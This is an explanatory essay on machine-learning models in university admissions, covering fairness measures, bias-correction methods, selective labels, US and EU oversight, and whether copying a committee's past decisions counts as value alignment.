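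$$1-\frac{2M_0M_1}{M(M-1)}$$

This is the chance that two different models picked at random agree about the applicant. It is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. The researchers called a result consistent if it was at least 0.95, which requires about 97.5 percent of the models to agree.

| Result across the 1,000 models | With race | Without race |
|---|---|---|
| Consistently in the top group | 9% | 5% |
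| Consistently outside it | 60% | 53% |
| Depends on the sample | 31% | 42% |

Since the top group contains 20 percent of applicants, fewer than half of its places went to people whom nearly every model would have chosen. When the models did not use race, only about a quarter did. The rest went to people who could have missed out if the researchers had happened to draw a different sample, even with the same applicant files, university and past decisions.

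Removing race probably had this effect because race was a strong predictor of the old decisions. Without it, more applicants had similar predicted chances, so small changes in the training data could move them across the cut-off. But results for Black applicants became slightly more consistent because, with race removed, more of them fell below the cut-off every time.

Lee, Harvey and colleagues conclude that ending affirmative action won't end complaints once blamed on it, such as that colleges turn away applicants with excellent test scores. There are more strong applicants than places, and chance helps decide who gets in. This is persuasive, but an applicant may reasonably object more to losing a place because of race than to losing one by luck.

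### Equal treatment as the test

The paper treats the fall from 53 to 20 percent as a harm. Someone who thinks that colleges should treat applicants equally, whatever the make-up of the class, would see it as evidence of how much race had counted before. An op-ed in the New York Post, *Why the End of Affirmative Action Is Good for Black Science Students* (2023), quotes the majority opinion's statement that "eliminating racial discrimination means eliminating all of it". On this view, the right question is whether an applicant would have got the same result if their race alone had been different.

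The university's own figures give this side a strong argument. They imply that the committee admitted about 16 percent of applicants from under-represented minorities and 3 percent of the others in the test season. Letters, transcripts or recruitment that the researchers didn't have data on may explain some of that gap, but the models' heavy reliance on race makes it unlikely that they explain all of it. The op-ed also disputes that the ruling will hurt minorities' careers and suggests that it may help them. The ranking study can't test that claim about later results.

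The Manhattan Institute (2023), a conservative think tank, extends the objection to substitutes for affirmative action. It argues that a preference for poorer applicants, though it doesn't mention race, isn't race-blind if a college sized the preference to restore the previous racial balance. The same objection would apply to a college that kept adjusting a model's weights on income and school type until the minority share returned to 53 percent.

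In 2006, when a state ban already prevented the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) from considering race in admissions, protests over low Black enrolment led it to redesign its admissions process. Zitzewitz (2025), in *The Academic Consequences of Affirmative Action Bans Combined with Diversity Targets*, argues that a college that must ignore race but wants more minority students will favour applicants within every racial group who resemble under-represented minorities in other respects. According to Zitzewitz's abstract, the redesign raised the minority share of admitted students by about 3 percentage points, but most of its effects were on who got in within each group. Admission rates fell in every group for applicants with high SAT scores, low incomes and less educated parents. The study compared the new decisions with the preferences revealed by UCLA's earlier ones, so an archive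 of past decisions can help in judging a policy even if a college should no longer copy those decisions.

The equal-treatment test is clear and easy to apply to a committee's current rules, but applying it to a model trained on old decisions takes more than deleting the race column. In the calculus example, part of the old racial preference remains in the adjustment for type of school, and someone who wants all racial preferences gone should object to that as well. The test also doesn't settle whether a college should penalise applicants for courses their schools didn't teach, or favour the children of alumni.

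Group make-up is a poor target for a model, partly for the legal reason that Faegre Drinker describes. A college that now tried to keep its racial make-up close to that of its last class, the standard in the 2023 study, would take a serious legal risk. Figures by group are still useful for finding problems. If a group's share of the top-ranked files falls from 53 to 20 percent, the college should find out which inputs caused the drop, whatever it then decides to do.

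### Oversight in the United States

The federal government has been collecting evidence about colleges' decisions more actively than about their models. In August 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Education to require more admissions data from colleges, including the race and sex of applicants, admitted students and enrolled students, and measures of academic achievement such as grades and test scores.

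The Justice Department investigates individual universities. Harmeet Dhillon, who had just announced her resignation as head of its Civil Rights Division, said in November 2026 that she had opened more than 100 investigations and that dozens of universities were sending data every quarter. The Harvard Crimson reported in *Former DOJ Civil Rights Chief Says Division Exploring AI Use* (2026) that the division has traditionally relied on statisticians to analyse admissions data and is now exploring the use of AI. Dhillon did not say which tools it was considering or how it would use them. The department sued Harvard for admissions records, but a federal judge dismissed the case on 2 November 2026 because the government had not met procedural requirements.

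An investigator looking for racial preferences in such records is likely to fit a model of the committee's decisions, as Harvard's own research office did. The result would be uncertain, as Harvard's was, because the model leaves out things the committee read. An AI tool would have the same limitation, and a university would find its result harder to check if the department can't explain how the tool reached it. A college's own ranking model could be better evidence, because investigators could repeat Joe Collier's test from St George's if the model has a race column. Otherwise, they would have to examine the training data.

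Congress is still finding out what colleges do. On 7 September 2026 the House Committee on Education and Workforce asked the Government Accountability Office three questions, which cover scholarships as well as admissions:

- How do colleges use AI to select students, and how widespread is this?
- How do they make sure that its outputs are accurate and treat applicants impartially?
- How do they identify and deal with applicants' own use of AI, and how well does that work?

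The House education committee noted reports that some colleges use, or are considering using, AI for final decisions. Its chairman, Tim Walberg, a Michigan Republican, said the answers to its questions should help determine "whether Congress should act" (Mitchell, 2026, *House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions*).

A college might report that its model is accurate because it agrees with 90 percent of the committee's decisions. If those decisions date from before 2023, high agreement could mean that the model has kept a racial preference. The Government Accountability Office would learn more by asking which years the training data came from and what rules the committee followed then than by asking for the agreement rate.

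*Students at Stake*, a report that Student Defense published the same month, focuses on protecting students. Sanchez writes that it warns of bias, loss of privacy and poor disclosure, and of discriminatory targeting or misleading messages in recruitment and financial aid. Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat who sits on the House committee, responded to the report by calling for clear guardrails. The report asks college leaders whether they have policies that make someone accountable for an AI product, whether they are open about it, and whether it benefits students. These are sensible questions to ask before buying a product, but a college can answer them all well and still train a model on past decisions that it could not lawfully make now.

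### Admissions under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, regulates the systems themselves and treats those that determine access or admission to educational institutions as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that do only preparatory work, but not those that profile people. Predicting an applicant's chances from a personal record probably counts as profiling, even if a supplier argues that the software only sorts files.

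The Act gives most duties to the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. A provider must manage the system's risks and check its training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also document how the system works, make sure the system keeps logs, and design it so that people can oversee it. A university that uses the system must monitor how it performs, tell applicants that the system is being used, and assign competent people to oversee it. A university that builds its own model, as Texas did with GRADE, would have both sets of duties.

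These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in this category. The National Law Review also lists education among the uses with the new date. The duties were delayed partly because technical standards were not ready. A provider that follows official standards is legally presumed to have met the requirements those standards cover. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

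The high-risk rules apply to a system put into service before December 2027 only if its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which would include systems at public universities if the law counts those universities as public authorities. The regulation doesn't specify whether retraining a model on newer decisions is a significant change in design. If it is, a private university could avoid the new duties by keeping an old model unchanged, even after the university's admissions rules had changed.

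The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to look for bias. European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such information to detect and correct bias in exceptional cases, and the amendment extends this permission to organisations that use the systems, including universities. They may use the information only if other data would not work, and they must keep it secure, not share it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. A university could then compare a model's treatment of ethnic groups without making ethnicity an input to the ranking. The regulation does not require a university to make this comparison if it only uses the system and is not its provider.

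## Correcting the model or changing what it predicts

A college that distrusts its past decisions can try to correct its model of the committee, or train a model to predict something else, such as who will graduate. Correcting the model requires choosing a measure of fairness, and the same model can be fair by one common measure and unfair by another.

### Three measures of fairness

We write $\hat y=1$ when a model selects an applicant, and $y=1$ when the applicant should be selected according to whatever record the college treats as correct. We call the two groups A and B.

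Equal selection rates, which computer scientists call statistical parity, means that the model selects the same share of each group:

$$P(\hat y=1\mid A)=P(\hat y=1\mid B)$$

Auditors report either the difference between the two rates or their ratio. In *Predicting College Freshman GPA*, a 2025 study for the testing company ACT, Edgar Sanchez describes a rule of thumb from US guidelines on employment discrimination. A group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate, and a lower figure is a reason to investigate, not proof of bias. This measure ignores qualifications, so a college could satisfy it by choosing the best applicants from A and picking applicants from B at random.

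Equal true positive rates, also called equal opportunity, considers only the applicants who should be selected:

$$P(\hat y=1\mid y=1,A)=P(\hat y=1\mid y=1,B)$$

If the model finds 90 percent of the deserving applicants in group A, it must also find 90 percent of those in group B. Checking this requires knowing who was deserving, and studies of admissions usually assume that the committee judged this correctly.

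Similar treatment of similar applicants ignores groups altogether. One way to measure it is to compare each applicant's result with the average result of the *k* most similar applicants, written $N_k(i)$ for applicant *i*:

$$C=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\left|\hat y_i-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_k(i)}\hat y_j\right|$$

This consistency score is 1 if all applicants get the same result as their neighbours. It depends heavily on how the researchers decide which applicants are similar.

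The measures conflict if, for example, 50 of 100 applicants in A are deserving and 25 of 100 in B. A model that selects exactly those 75 people has equal true positive rates, but it selects applicants from A at twice the rate of applicants from B. It could equalise the selection rates only by passing over deserving people in A or selecting undeserving people in B.

### Changing the data, the training or the cut-off

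Reweighing changes how much each past decision counts when a modeller fits the model. Every combination of group *g* and decision *y* gets the weight

$$w(g,y)=\frac{P(g)\,P(y)}{P(g,y)}$$

If a committee admitted 80 of 500 applicants from group A and 48 of 500 from group B, each person admitted from A gets a weight of 0.8 and each person admitted from B gets about 1.33, so each set counts as 64 people. The rejected applicants get weights close to 1. The model then learns from a record in which the two groups appear to have been admitted at the same rate.

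Reweighing can still leave the rankings unequal. In the example of two schools, which used these same numbers, it would narrow the predictions for strong applicants from 0.368 and 0.272 to about 0.332 and 0.310. Everyone at the favoured type of school would still rank above everyone at the other, so a cut-off would admit the same people as before.

A college can also relabel the data. Staff could reread borderline files and correct the decisions they now think were wrong, or software could switch 16 borderline rejections in B to admissions and 16 borderline admissions in A to rejections. Using software is much cheaper, but it assumes that the committee's mistakes were all near the borderline.

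Another option is to put a constraint on the fitting itself. If $L$ measures how badly the model fits the past decisions, the computer looks for the weights that give the

$$\text{smallest } L \quad\text{such that}\quad \left|\mathrm{TPR}_A-\mathrm{TPR}_B\right|\le\varepsilon$$

where TPR is the true positive rate and ε is the largest gap the college will tolerate. The model needs to know applicants' groups during training but not when it scores new applicants.

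The college can leave the model unchanged and set a different cut-off for each group, such as admitting applicants from A who score above 0.6 and applicants from B who score above 0.5. This is the simplest correction to carry out and explain, but applicants with the same score can get different decisions because of their group, which US colleges are no longer allowed to do on the basis of race.

### Consistency in 870 applications

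*Understanding Fairness-Accuracy Trade-offs in Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Lee and Lim, 2024) compared models with human reviewers on the consistency score. The researchers used 870 applicant profiles from a single admissions cycle, with results from the A-level and O-level school examinations, answers to personal questions and accounts of leadership. They turned the text into numbers with BERT, a language model, and held back 87 profiles, a tenth of the total, for testing.

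| | Agreement with final offers | Consistency: recommendations | Consistency: offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | – | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Boosted decision trees | 79% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Neural network | 83% | 0.81 | 0.78 |

The models' advantage in consistency is 14.08 to 18.79 percentage points in the abstract, but about 14.5 to 24.4 in the paper's results. Either way, it is large. The neural network also predicted the offers about as well as the reviewers' own shortlist, which matched the offers in about 82 percent of cases.

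The human scores look very poor, since even a lottery would average at least 0.5. Liu and colleagues see them as a sign of possible cognitive bias. However, they used BERT's numbers to decide which applicants were similar, and two files with similar numbers may look quite different to a reader. The study contains some evidence of this, because a simple method that predicted each result from the five most similar applicants agreed with only 69 percent of the offers. The other models took the same numbers as inputs, so they would tend to treat applicants with similar numbers alike, whether or not the applicants were really similar.

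Greater consistency does not always mean greater equity, even with a perfect measure of similarity. Suppose 100 applicants from city schools and 100 from rural schools are equally strong, but their essays describe different lives, so each applicant's nearest neighbours come from the same kind of school. A committee admits 60 of the city applicants and 40 of the rural ones, with no pattern within each group. Its consistency score is about 0.52. A model that learns to prefer city schools admits all 100 city applicants and no rural ones. Its consistency score is the maximum of 1, but the gap in selection rates has grown from 20 percentage points to 100.

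Liu and colleagues didn't report results by demographic group or try to correct a model, so their data can't show whether the more consistent models were fairer to any group. They suggest using a model to flag cases for a second look when its output differs from the reviewers' judgement. NYU's residency programme did this with rejected applicants. This use doesn't require believing that the model is fairer than the reviewers.

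### Six years of applications to a School of Science

The committee's decisions in *Bias Analysis of AI Models for Undergraduate Student Admissions* (Van Busum and Fang, 2024) mostly followed a fixed rule. The data covered about 19,500 people who applied to a large urban university between autumn 2017 and spring 2023, and the label was direct admission to its School of Science. At first, applicants needed a grade average of at least 3.0 and an SAT score (or its equivalent) of at least 1080. From spring 2021 they could withhold their scores, but those who did needed an average of 3.3 and evidence of readiness for university mathematics.

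Van Busum and Fang fitted a support vector machine, which finds the best straight boundary between admitted and rejected applicants. Its inputs included gender, race and whether the applicant was the first in the family to attend college. They repeated this 500 times with different random splits of the data. In the table, "found" is the percentage of admitted applicants whom the model would also admit, and "wrongly admitted" is the percentage of rejected applicants whom it would admit.

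| Data used | Measure | First-generation | Others | Non-white | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores required (11,600 people) | Found | 85.2 | 91.6 | 86.5 | 92.1 |
| | Wrongly admitted | 10.7 | 17.7 | 11.3 | 19.7 |
| Scores optional (7,900 people) | Found | 94.2 | 95.4 | 93.5 | 96.4 |
| | Wrongly admitted | 24.5 | 27.3 | 24.4 | 29.5 |
| All years, scores removed | Found | 80.6 | 90.5 | 83.5 | 91.5 |
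| | Wrongly admitted | 29.0 | 34.2 | 28.4 | 37.4 |

When the researchers removed test scores from all six years of data, the model missed about 19 percent of the first-generation applicants the School had admitted, compared with under 10 percent of other admitted applicants. White applicants and those with college-educated parents also benefited more often from the model's mistakes. Most of this disparity doesn't show up in the model's rate of agreement with the School's decisions, because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. In one run on the cohort required to submit scores, agreement was 87.3 percent for first-generation applicants and 89.0 percent for the rest.

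These gaps don't come from prejudiced readers. Van Busum and Fang stress that they measured the model's errors, not the fairness of the School's policy. The model probably couldn't reproduce the rule exactly, so its predictions in uncertain cases relied on traits that usually went with admission. If first-generation applicants met the thresholds less often, the model would tend to predict rejection for borderline applicants from that group and admission for other borderline applicants. A model can therefore treat groups unequally even when it was trained on a rule that applied the same thresholds to everyone.

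Van Busum and Fang left correcting the model to future work, so their study has no before-and-after figures for a corrected model. It does show how an institution's rule change affects who qualifies. Among people who applied when scores were required, 18 percent of those who met the original thresholds were first-generation, compared with 24 percent of those who met the later threshold. The non-white share rose from 33 to 39 percent. Adjusting the model to match the old decisions better would not have produced these increases.

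### Two corrections for graduate admissions

Prakash (2025) tried to correct a model in a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, *Identifying, Measuring, and Addressing Algorithmic Bias in AI Admission Systems*. The data came from 9,315 applications to master's and doctoral programmes in computer science at a large public university between 2014 and 2024, and included grades, test scores and personal characteristics but no essays or letters. Prakash trained a neural network on the decisions up to 2022, tuned it on those from 2023 and tested it on the 1,486 from 2024. Its predictions matched 73.8 percent of the 2024 decisions.

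Prakash reweighted the training data by citizenship, the trait with the largest gap, and retrained the network. As a separate correction, Prakash applied calibrated equalized odds to the original network, one trait at a time. This method changed some of the network's outputs to bring two groups' error rates closer together.

In the table, a ratio of 0.34 means the first group's selection rate was 34 percent of the second group's. The gap in true positive rates is in percentage points, and a minus sign means the first group's rate was lower.

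| Groups compared | Measure | Past decisions | Model | Reweighed by citizenship | Outputs adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-citizens and US citizens | Selection ratio | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| | True positive gap | – | −54 | −87 | −54 |
| Women or gender-neutral applicants and men | Selection ratio | 0.96 | 1.29 | 0.73 | 1.33 |
| | True positive gap | – | +21 | −4 | +23 |
| Other races and Asian or white applicants | Selection ratio | 1.24 | 1.35 | 2.21 | 1.17 |
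| | True positive gap | – | −1 | +16 | 0 |
| Older and younger applicants | Selection ratio | 0.83 | 0.96 | 2.35 | No younger applicants selected |
| | True positive gap | – | −11 | +13 | +50 |

Reweighing by citizenship greatly widened the citizenship gap. The published figures imply that the original network selected about 93 percent of US citizens and 23 percent of everyone else, and that the reweighed network selected 97 percent and 8 percent. The method gives extra weight to admitted non-citizens, so it should have narrowed the gap. The cause could be a mistake in applying the weights or a network whose results vary a lot between training runs, but the thesis doesn't establish which.

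Agreement with the department's decisions still rose to 81 percent. US citizens sent in fewer than a tenth of the applications, so the reweighed network must have rejected far more people overall. Rejecting more people often raises agreement at a selective department. Anyone who looked only at the agreement rate would have thought the new network was better.

For gender, reweighing cut the gap in true positive rates from 21 points to 4, which Prakash counts as a success. But women had been selected at a higher rate than men, and after reweighing their rate was 73 percent of the men's, below the 80 percent rule of thumb. Adjusting the outputs made both measures slightly worse.

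The best result in the thesis is for race, where the gaps in true positive and false positive rates were zero to four decimal places after the adjustment, although the groups' selection rates still differed. This is suspicious, because two groups of different sizes would hardly ever match so closely unless the adjusted outputs repeated the department's actual decisions, which would make both gaps zero. The same adjustment for age left the model selecting nobody from the younger group, so there is little reason to trust the method as Prakash applied it.

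Corrections of this kind also require knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Prakash found that the number of applicants who didn't report their race rose by 66 percent between 2023 and 2024. A correction based on applicants who report their race may not work for those who don't, if the two sets of applicants differ.

### Measuring errors against a biased record

All three studies count a model's prediction as an error when it differs from the recorded decision. This is a problem for any college that wants to do better than its record, because the measure would count any improvement on a past decision as an error.

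Suppose again that a committee admitted 80 applicants from A and 48 from B, out of 1,000 in total. The groups are equally strong, and by assumption a fairer policy would admit 64 from each. To follow that policy, the college must change 32 of the committee's decisions, rejecting 16 people from A whom the committee admitted and admitting 16 from B whom it rejected. The table compares this policy with an exact copy of the committee and with a policy that makes 32 changes in the opposite direction.

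| Policy | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Agreement with the record | True positive rate in A | True positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 80 | 48 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fairer policy | 64 | 64 | 96.8% | 80% | 100% |
| Less fair policy | 96 | 32 | 96.8% | 100% | 67% |

The fairer policy and the less fair one both lower agreement with the record from 100 to 96.8 percent, so agreement falls equally whichever group a departure from the record helps. True positive rates are an even worse guide. By that measure, the exact copy looks perfectly fair because it admits everyone the committee admitted, while the fairer policy looks biased against A because it rejects 16 people whom the record labels as deserving.

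The same measure would give the right answer if it used a better record of who was deserving. If each group has 200 strong applicants and only strong applicants get in, the committee admitted 40 percent of the strong applicants from A and 24 percent from B, while the fairer policy admits 32 percent from each.

Even without better labels, a training constraint can sometimes correct for the committee's bias. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) proves that, for several kinds of bias in the training data, fitting a model with equal true positive rates across groups recovers the most accurate rule for the unbiased data. This can work if the committee overlooked strong applicants from B at random. The strong applicants it admitted are then a fair sample of all those in B, so a new model that selects 70 percent of them will select about 70 percent of all the strong applicants in B. The constraint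 may then make the model agree less with the old decisions but predict more accurately who is strong.

The proof doesn't help if the committee overlooked a particular kind of applicant. If it admitted strong applicants from B only when they had attended famous schools, a model could find all of those applicants and still miss the other strong ones from B. A college can rarely tell from its archive which kind of mistake its committee made. It needs evidence about applicants that didn't come from the committee, and the obvious source is what students did after they arrived.

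### Predicting success instead

In *Bring Algorithms into the Admissions Office*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal article, the Harvard economist Roland Fryer argued that choosing whom to admit is a statistical problem, not a philosophical one, and that machine learning can solve it far better than a committee can. The article's evidence includes a study in which algorithmic bail recommendations could have cut crime by up to 25 percent without jailing more people. Fryer also reports that hiring tools developed with dozens of firms reduced the loss of employees the firms wanted to keep by 47 percent.

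According to Boing Boing, a website that criticised the proposal, Fryer would train the model on applicants' grades, test scores, essays, family income and school resources. The model would learn what predicts success within each subgroup. Difficult courses might matter more than test scores for a black student at a rural public school in Georgia, while the depth of Advanced Placement courses might be decisive for a student at a private school near Boston. The education blogger Joanne Jacobs describes another article by Fryer, in which the inputs also include noncognitive skills.

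Boing Boing objects that the usual measures of success, such as grades and earnings, reflect unequal opportunities, and that analysing subgroups separately doesn't remove this problem. The objection is right about comparisons between groups. Separate predictions can help a college find the strongest applicants from rural Georgia, but if one of them is competing with someone from Boston for the last place, the college still has to compare the two on a common scale. Choosing that scale is at least partly the kind of philosophical question Fryer wants to avoid. Bail is an easier case, because a court mainly wants to know whether a defendant will commit a crime or fail to appear.

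### Should the predictor know an applicant's race?

Fryer's plan assumes that the same facts can mean different things for different applicants. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, had argued that a predictor should use race for this reason. In their view, a college's concern for fairness should affect how it uses the predictions, for example by setting different cut-offs for different groups, but not how it makes them.

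Suppose success depends equally on test scores and grades in a large group A, but only on grades in a small group B, because few applicants in B could afford to prepare for the test. A predictor that doesn't use group membership as an input will give scores and grades roughly equal weight, since most of the data come from A. It will therefore rank an applicant from B with a score of 90 and grades of 70 (an average of 80) above another from B with a score of 70 and grades of 85 (an average of 77.5), even though the second is more likely to succeed. However many applicants the college admits from B, it will choose better ones if the predictor uses group membership.

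Kleinberg and colleagues report an example from college admissions in which including race improved both equity and prediction quality. Hiding race from the predictor can therefore hurt the applicants it is meant to protect. The argument holds only if the college can set different cut-offs for different groups, which US colleges can't do by race but could do by something like family income.

How much a college would gain depends on whether the same facts mean different things in different groups, and in some data they hardly seem to. Sanchez used data on 4,711 students at ten public universities in one southern state to predict who would average a C or better in the first year. Leaving out race introduced no notable bias and may have improved fairness. Ordinary logistic regression also tended to do better on the fairness measures than a more complex method designed to be fair.

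The test wasn't very demanding, though. Sanchez treated a between-group ratio of 0.8 to 1.25 as acceptable, and a model that predicted a C for everyone would score a perfect 1 on three of the five ratios. Nearly all students in the state take ACT's exam at school, and ACT has a commercial interest in the study's recommendation to combine test scores with school grades.

### Students who were never admitted

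A college that trains a model on its own students' results has no results for the applicants it rejected, and these can be most of the results it needs. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 applicants have similar files, the committee admits 20 of them, and 16 of those graduate. If the college had admitted all 100, anywhere from 16 to 96 percent could have graduated. A modeller who assumes that the rejected 80 would have done as well as the admitted 20 will predict 80 percent, but that assumption ignores whatever the committee saw in the letters and essays.

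*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) proves that a model trained on students chosen by a biased committee can reverse the committee's bias rather than copy it.

Suppose groups A and B each have 300 applicants, all with identical grades and test scores. The committee also reads their recommendation letters, which nobody turns into data. The letters show that, in each group, 100 applicants have a 90 percent chance of graduating, 100 have a 70 percent chance and 100 have a 50 percent chance. The committee admits applicants from A if their chance is at least 70 percent, but it is prejudiced against B and requires at least 90 percent from applicants in that group. The modeller, who has only the grades, scores and group, can choose among three labels.

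| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation, using admitted students only | 80% | 90% |
| Admission, using all applicants | 67% | 33% |
| Admission followed by graduation, counting rejected applicants as failures | 53% | 30% |
| *True chance of graduating for all 300* | 70% | 70% |

The model that predicts graduation favours group B because the committee held B to a higher standard and admitted only its applicants with the best letters. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. The model that predicts the committee's decisions inherits the prejudice against B, and so does the model that counts every rejected applicant as a failure.

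The general argument is short. Let $Y$ be success, $x$ the recorded facts, and $U$ the amount by which unrecorded information raises or lowers an applicant's chance. The committee admits people whose $U$ is at least some level $T$. For group B,

$$E[Y\mid x,B,\text{admitted}]=E[Y\mid x,B]+E[U\mid x,B,\,U\ge T]$$

A more prejudiced committee sets a higher $T$ for B. This never lowers the last term, so the model's prediction for B never falls. Rambachan and Roth show that the result also holds when the decisions contain certain kinds of random noise. In their simulation based on New York police searches, the model became more favourable to African Americans as the simulated police became more biased against them.

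This is a strong argument for predicting results instead of decisions, but it depends on the committee having useful information that the model lacks and the college measuring success without bias. If instructors graded students from B more harshly, a model trained on grades would learn that bias too. The model must also be able to use group membership or reconstruct it from other inputs; otherwise, the effect can go in either direction. Reversal also doesn't make the predictions accurate. In the example, both groups have a true average of 70 percent, so the model overestimates A and overestimates B even more.

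The reversal also lowers the model's ratings of groups that a committee favoured. If the committee had admitted everyone in B with at least a 50 percent chance of graduating, the admitted students from B would have had an average chance of 70 percent, and the model would have rated B below A. Rambachan and Roth mention affirmative action as an example. A US college that trained a model on the results of students it admitted before 2023 might therefore underrate minority applicants compared with others with the same recorded facts.

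### Racial gaps in predicting who graduates

National surveys avoid part of the selective labels problem because they follow students wherever they enrol. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2023), in *Inside the Black Box*, published in AERA Open in 2024, used a US government study of people who were in tenth grade in 2002. The study had 15,244 students, according to AERA's summary, *Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*. Gándara and colleagues kept those who had attended a four-year college and predicted who would have a bachelor's degree eight years after they were due to finish high school. The inputs were facts that colleges commonly use, such as grades, family background and features of the high school.

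The models predicted worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic students, which would be unsurprising if those students graduated less often. More seriously, among students who did earn a degree, the models had wrongly predicted failure more often for Black and Hispanic students. A college that used such predictions to choose applicants would reject a larger share of the people in these groups who would have succeeded. Most of the earlier studies that Gándara and colleagues reviewed found the same pattern.

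This shows that replacing the committee's decisions with students' results isn't enough to make the errors equal. It doesn't contradict Rambachan and Roth, who compare more and less prejudiced committees and don't claim that the resulting model is fair. Gándara and colleagues suggest several reasons the errors may be unequal. The data for minority students may contain more mistakes or lack the facts that matter most for them, or the training data may include too few minority students who graduated. Even the survey has no college results for people who never enrolled in college.

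Gándara and colleagues then tried standard corrections, applying some to the data before training and others during training. Those applied during training narrowed the gap in predicted outcomes between racially advantaged and disadvantaged groups. No technique eliminated the gaps in predicted outcomes or accuracy on any of the four fairness measures. Removing race from the inputs is unlikely to help much either. The researchers cite two studies, one at a large research university and one in Virginia's community colleges, in which leaving out traits such as race made almost no difference to accuracy.

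Whether such a prediction harms a student depends on what the college does with it. Gándara and colleagues give the example of financial aid. A model that predicts lower completion rates for minority students is unfair by the standard of equal selection rates, but a college could use it to give those students more aid. The extra aid may be justified because minority students are generally more sensitive to price. An admissions office that used the same predictions to rank applicants would admit fewer minority students.

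## Does matching a committee align a system with it?

Correcting a model makes sense only if the college wants something other than what its committee has been doing. A college that is happy with its committee may want a model that simply follows it, and may take a high rate of agreement as proof that the model does. AI researchers would treat that conclusion as a claim about alignment, which usually means making a system act according to human intentions or values.

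LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects that the usual definition leaves out whose values count, and would ask instead whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the technical problem of building values into a system so that it reliably does what it should from the normative problem of choosing which values to build in. High agreement on new files is good evidence that a developer has solved the technical problem for one target, the committee's past decisions, but no evidence that those decisions were the right target.

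### What a system could follow

Gabriel, who works at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six things a system could follow. The table applies them to an invented department whose reviewers have a written rule to prefer applicants with research experience.

| The system follows | Whom it would favour |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Anyone who lists research experience, even a week of washing glassware |
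| Expressed intentions | Applicants who show they can do research, which is what the faculty meant by the rule |
| Revealed preferences | Applicants from universities with famous laboratories, because the faculty usually admitted them |
| Informed preferences | Whomever the faculty would choose with full information and sound reasoning, perhaps including someone whose college had no laboratory |
| Interests | Whoever would do the department the most good, whether or not the faculty would choose them |
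| Values | Whoever the department ought to admit, considering what it owes to applicants and society |

A model of the committee falls under revealed preferences, but it does less than the systems Gabriel describes, which observe people, work out what they are trying to achieve and help them achieve it. The model only predicts what the committee will choose, even when that choice works against the committee's own aims.

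Gabriel also gives reasons not to rely on revealed preferences alone. People choose badly when they lack information, and some of their preferences harm others. People with few opportunities may learn to want less. Some students never apply to a famous university because they assume it isn't for them, so an archive contains no decisions about them. Choices also reveal preferences only in situations people have faced, so a committee that has never read an essay written by a chatbot has not revealed how it would judge one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for alignment.

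A well-informed committee could still want to keep some group out, so aligning a system with informed preferences corrects for ignorance but not malice. This is one reason Gabriel goes on to consider aligning systems with values. But people reasonably disagree about values, so Gabriel looks for a fair way to choose principles instead of trying to identify the one true moral theory.

### The case for copying the committee

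A university gives its faculty authority over admissions because they know the field and will have to teach the people they choose. If a department prefers theorists to experimenters, a programmer who would have chosen differently has no standing to overrule it. By training a model to copy the department's decisions, the programmer respects that authority.

A model that copies the committee's past decisions is also easy to check against old files that the developer held back from training, but the department has no such test for a model of the committee's better judgement.

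Departing from the record can also give power to the wrong person. Suppose a developer decides that the committee was too hard on applicants from rural colleges and raises their scores by 5 points. The change may well be an improvement, but the developer has made admissions policy without a vote, and the faculty may not know about it. Gabriel similarly worries that building a single moral doctrine into an AI system would impose it on people who don't share it.

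### Disagreement, mistakes and other people's claims

One difficulty is that a committee may not want any one thing. Suppose three professors have one place left and rank the last three applicants like this:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor 1 | Hana | Ivo | Jun |
| Professor 2 | Ivo | Jun | Hana |
| Professor 3 | Jun | Hana | Ivo |

Two of the three prefer Hana to Ivo, two prefer Ivo to Jun, and two prefer Jun to Hana. If the chair holds a vote between two applicants and then puts the winner up against the third, the applicant left out of the first vote gets the place. The archive will record one admission and two rejections, and a model will treat them as facts about the applicants even though they depended on the order of the votes. Gabriel notes that economists have proved more general results showing that every rule for combining people's rankings violates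 some mild condition of reasonableness.

Members who lose a vote usually accept the result as the department's decision, so someone who favours copying can argue that the archive is still the best record of what the department chose. That seems right for the applicants the committee voted on, but less convincing for new ones. Members accept a vote partly because they had a chance to argue about the applicant, whereas a system that copies past decisions judges a new applicant by the results of arguments about other people.

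Committees also make choices that they would disown, as NYU's residency directors found when they went back to applicants whom their reviewers had rejected. A defender of copying the archive can ask who decides which choices were mistakes. If the developer decides, the problem is the same as with the 5 points for rural colleges. But the committee can decide for itself, and the argument from authority then counts against copying the archive. If the faculty have the right to choose, they also have the right to change their minds, and the current members may have cast few of the votes in a ten-year archive. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) makes a similar criticism of language models trained on people's ratings, which keep following a fixed snapshot of preferences while people and the world change.

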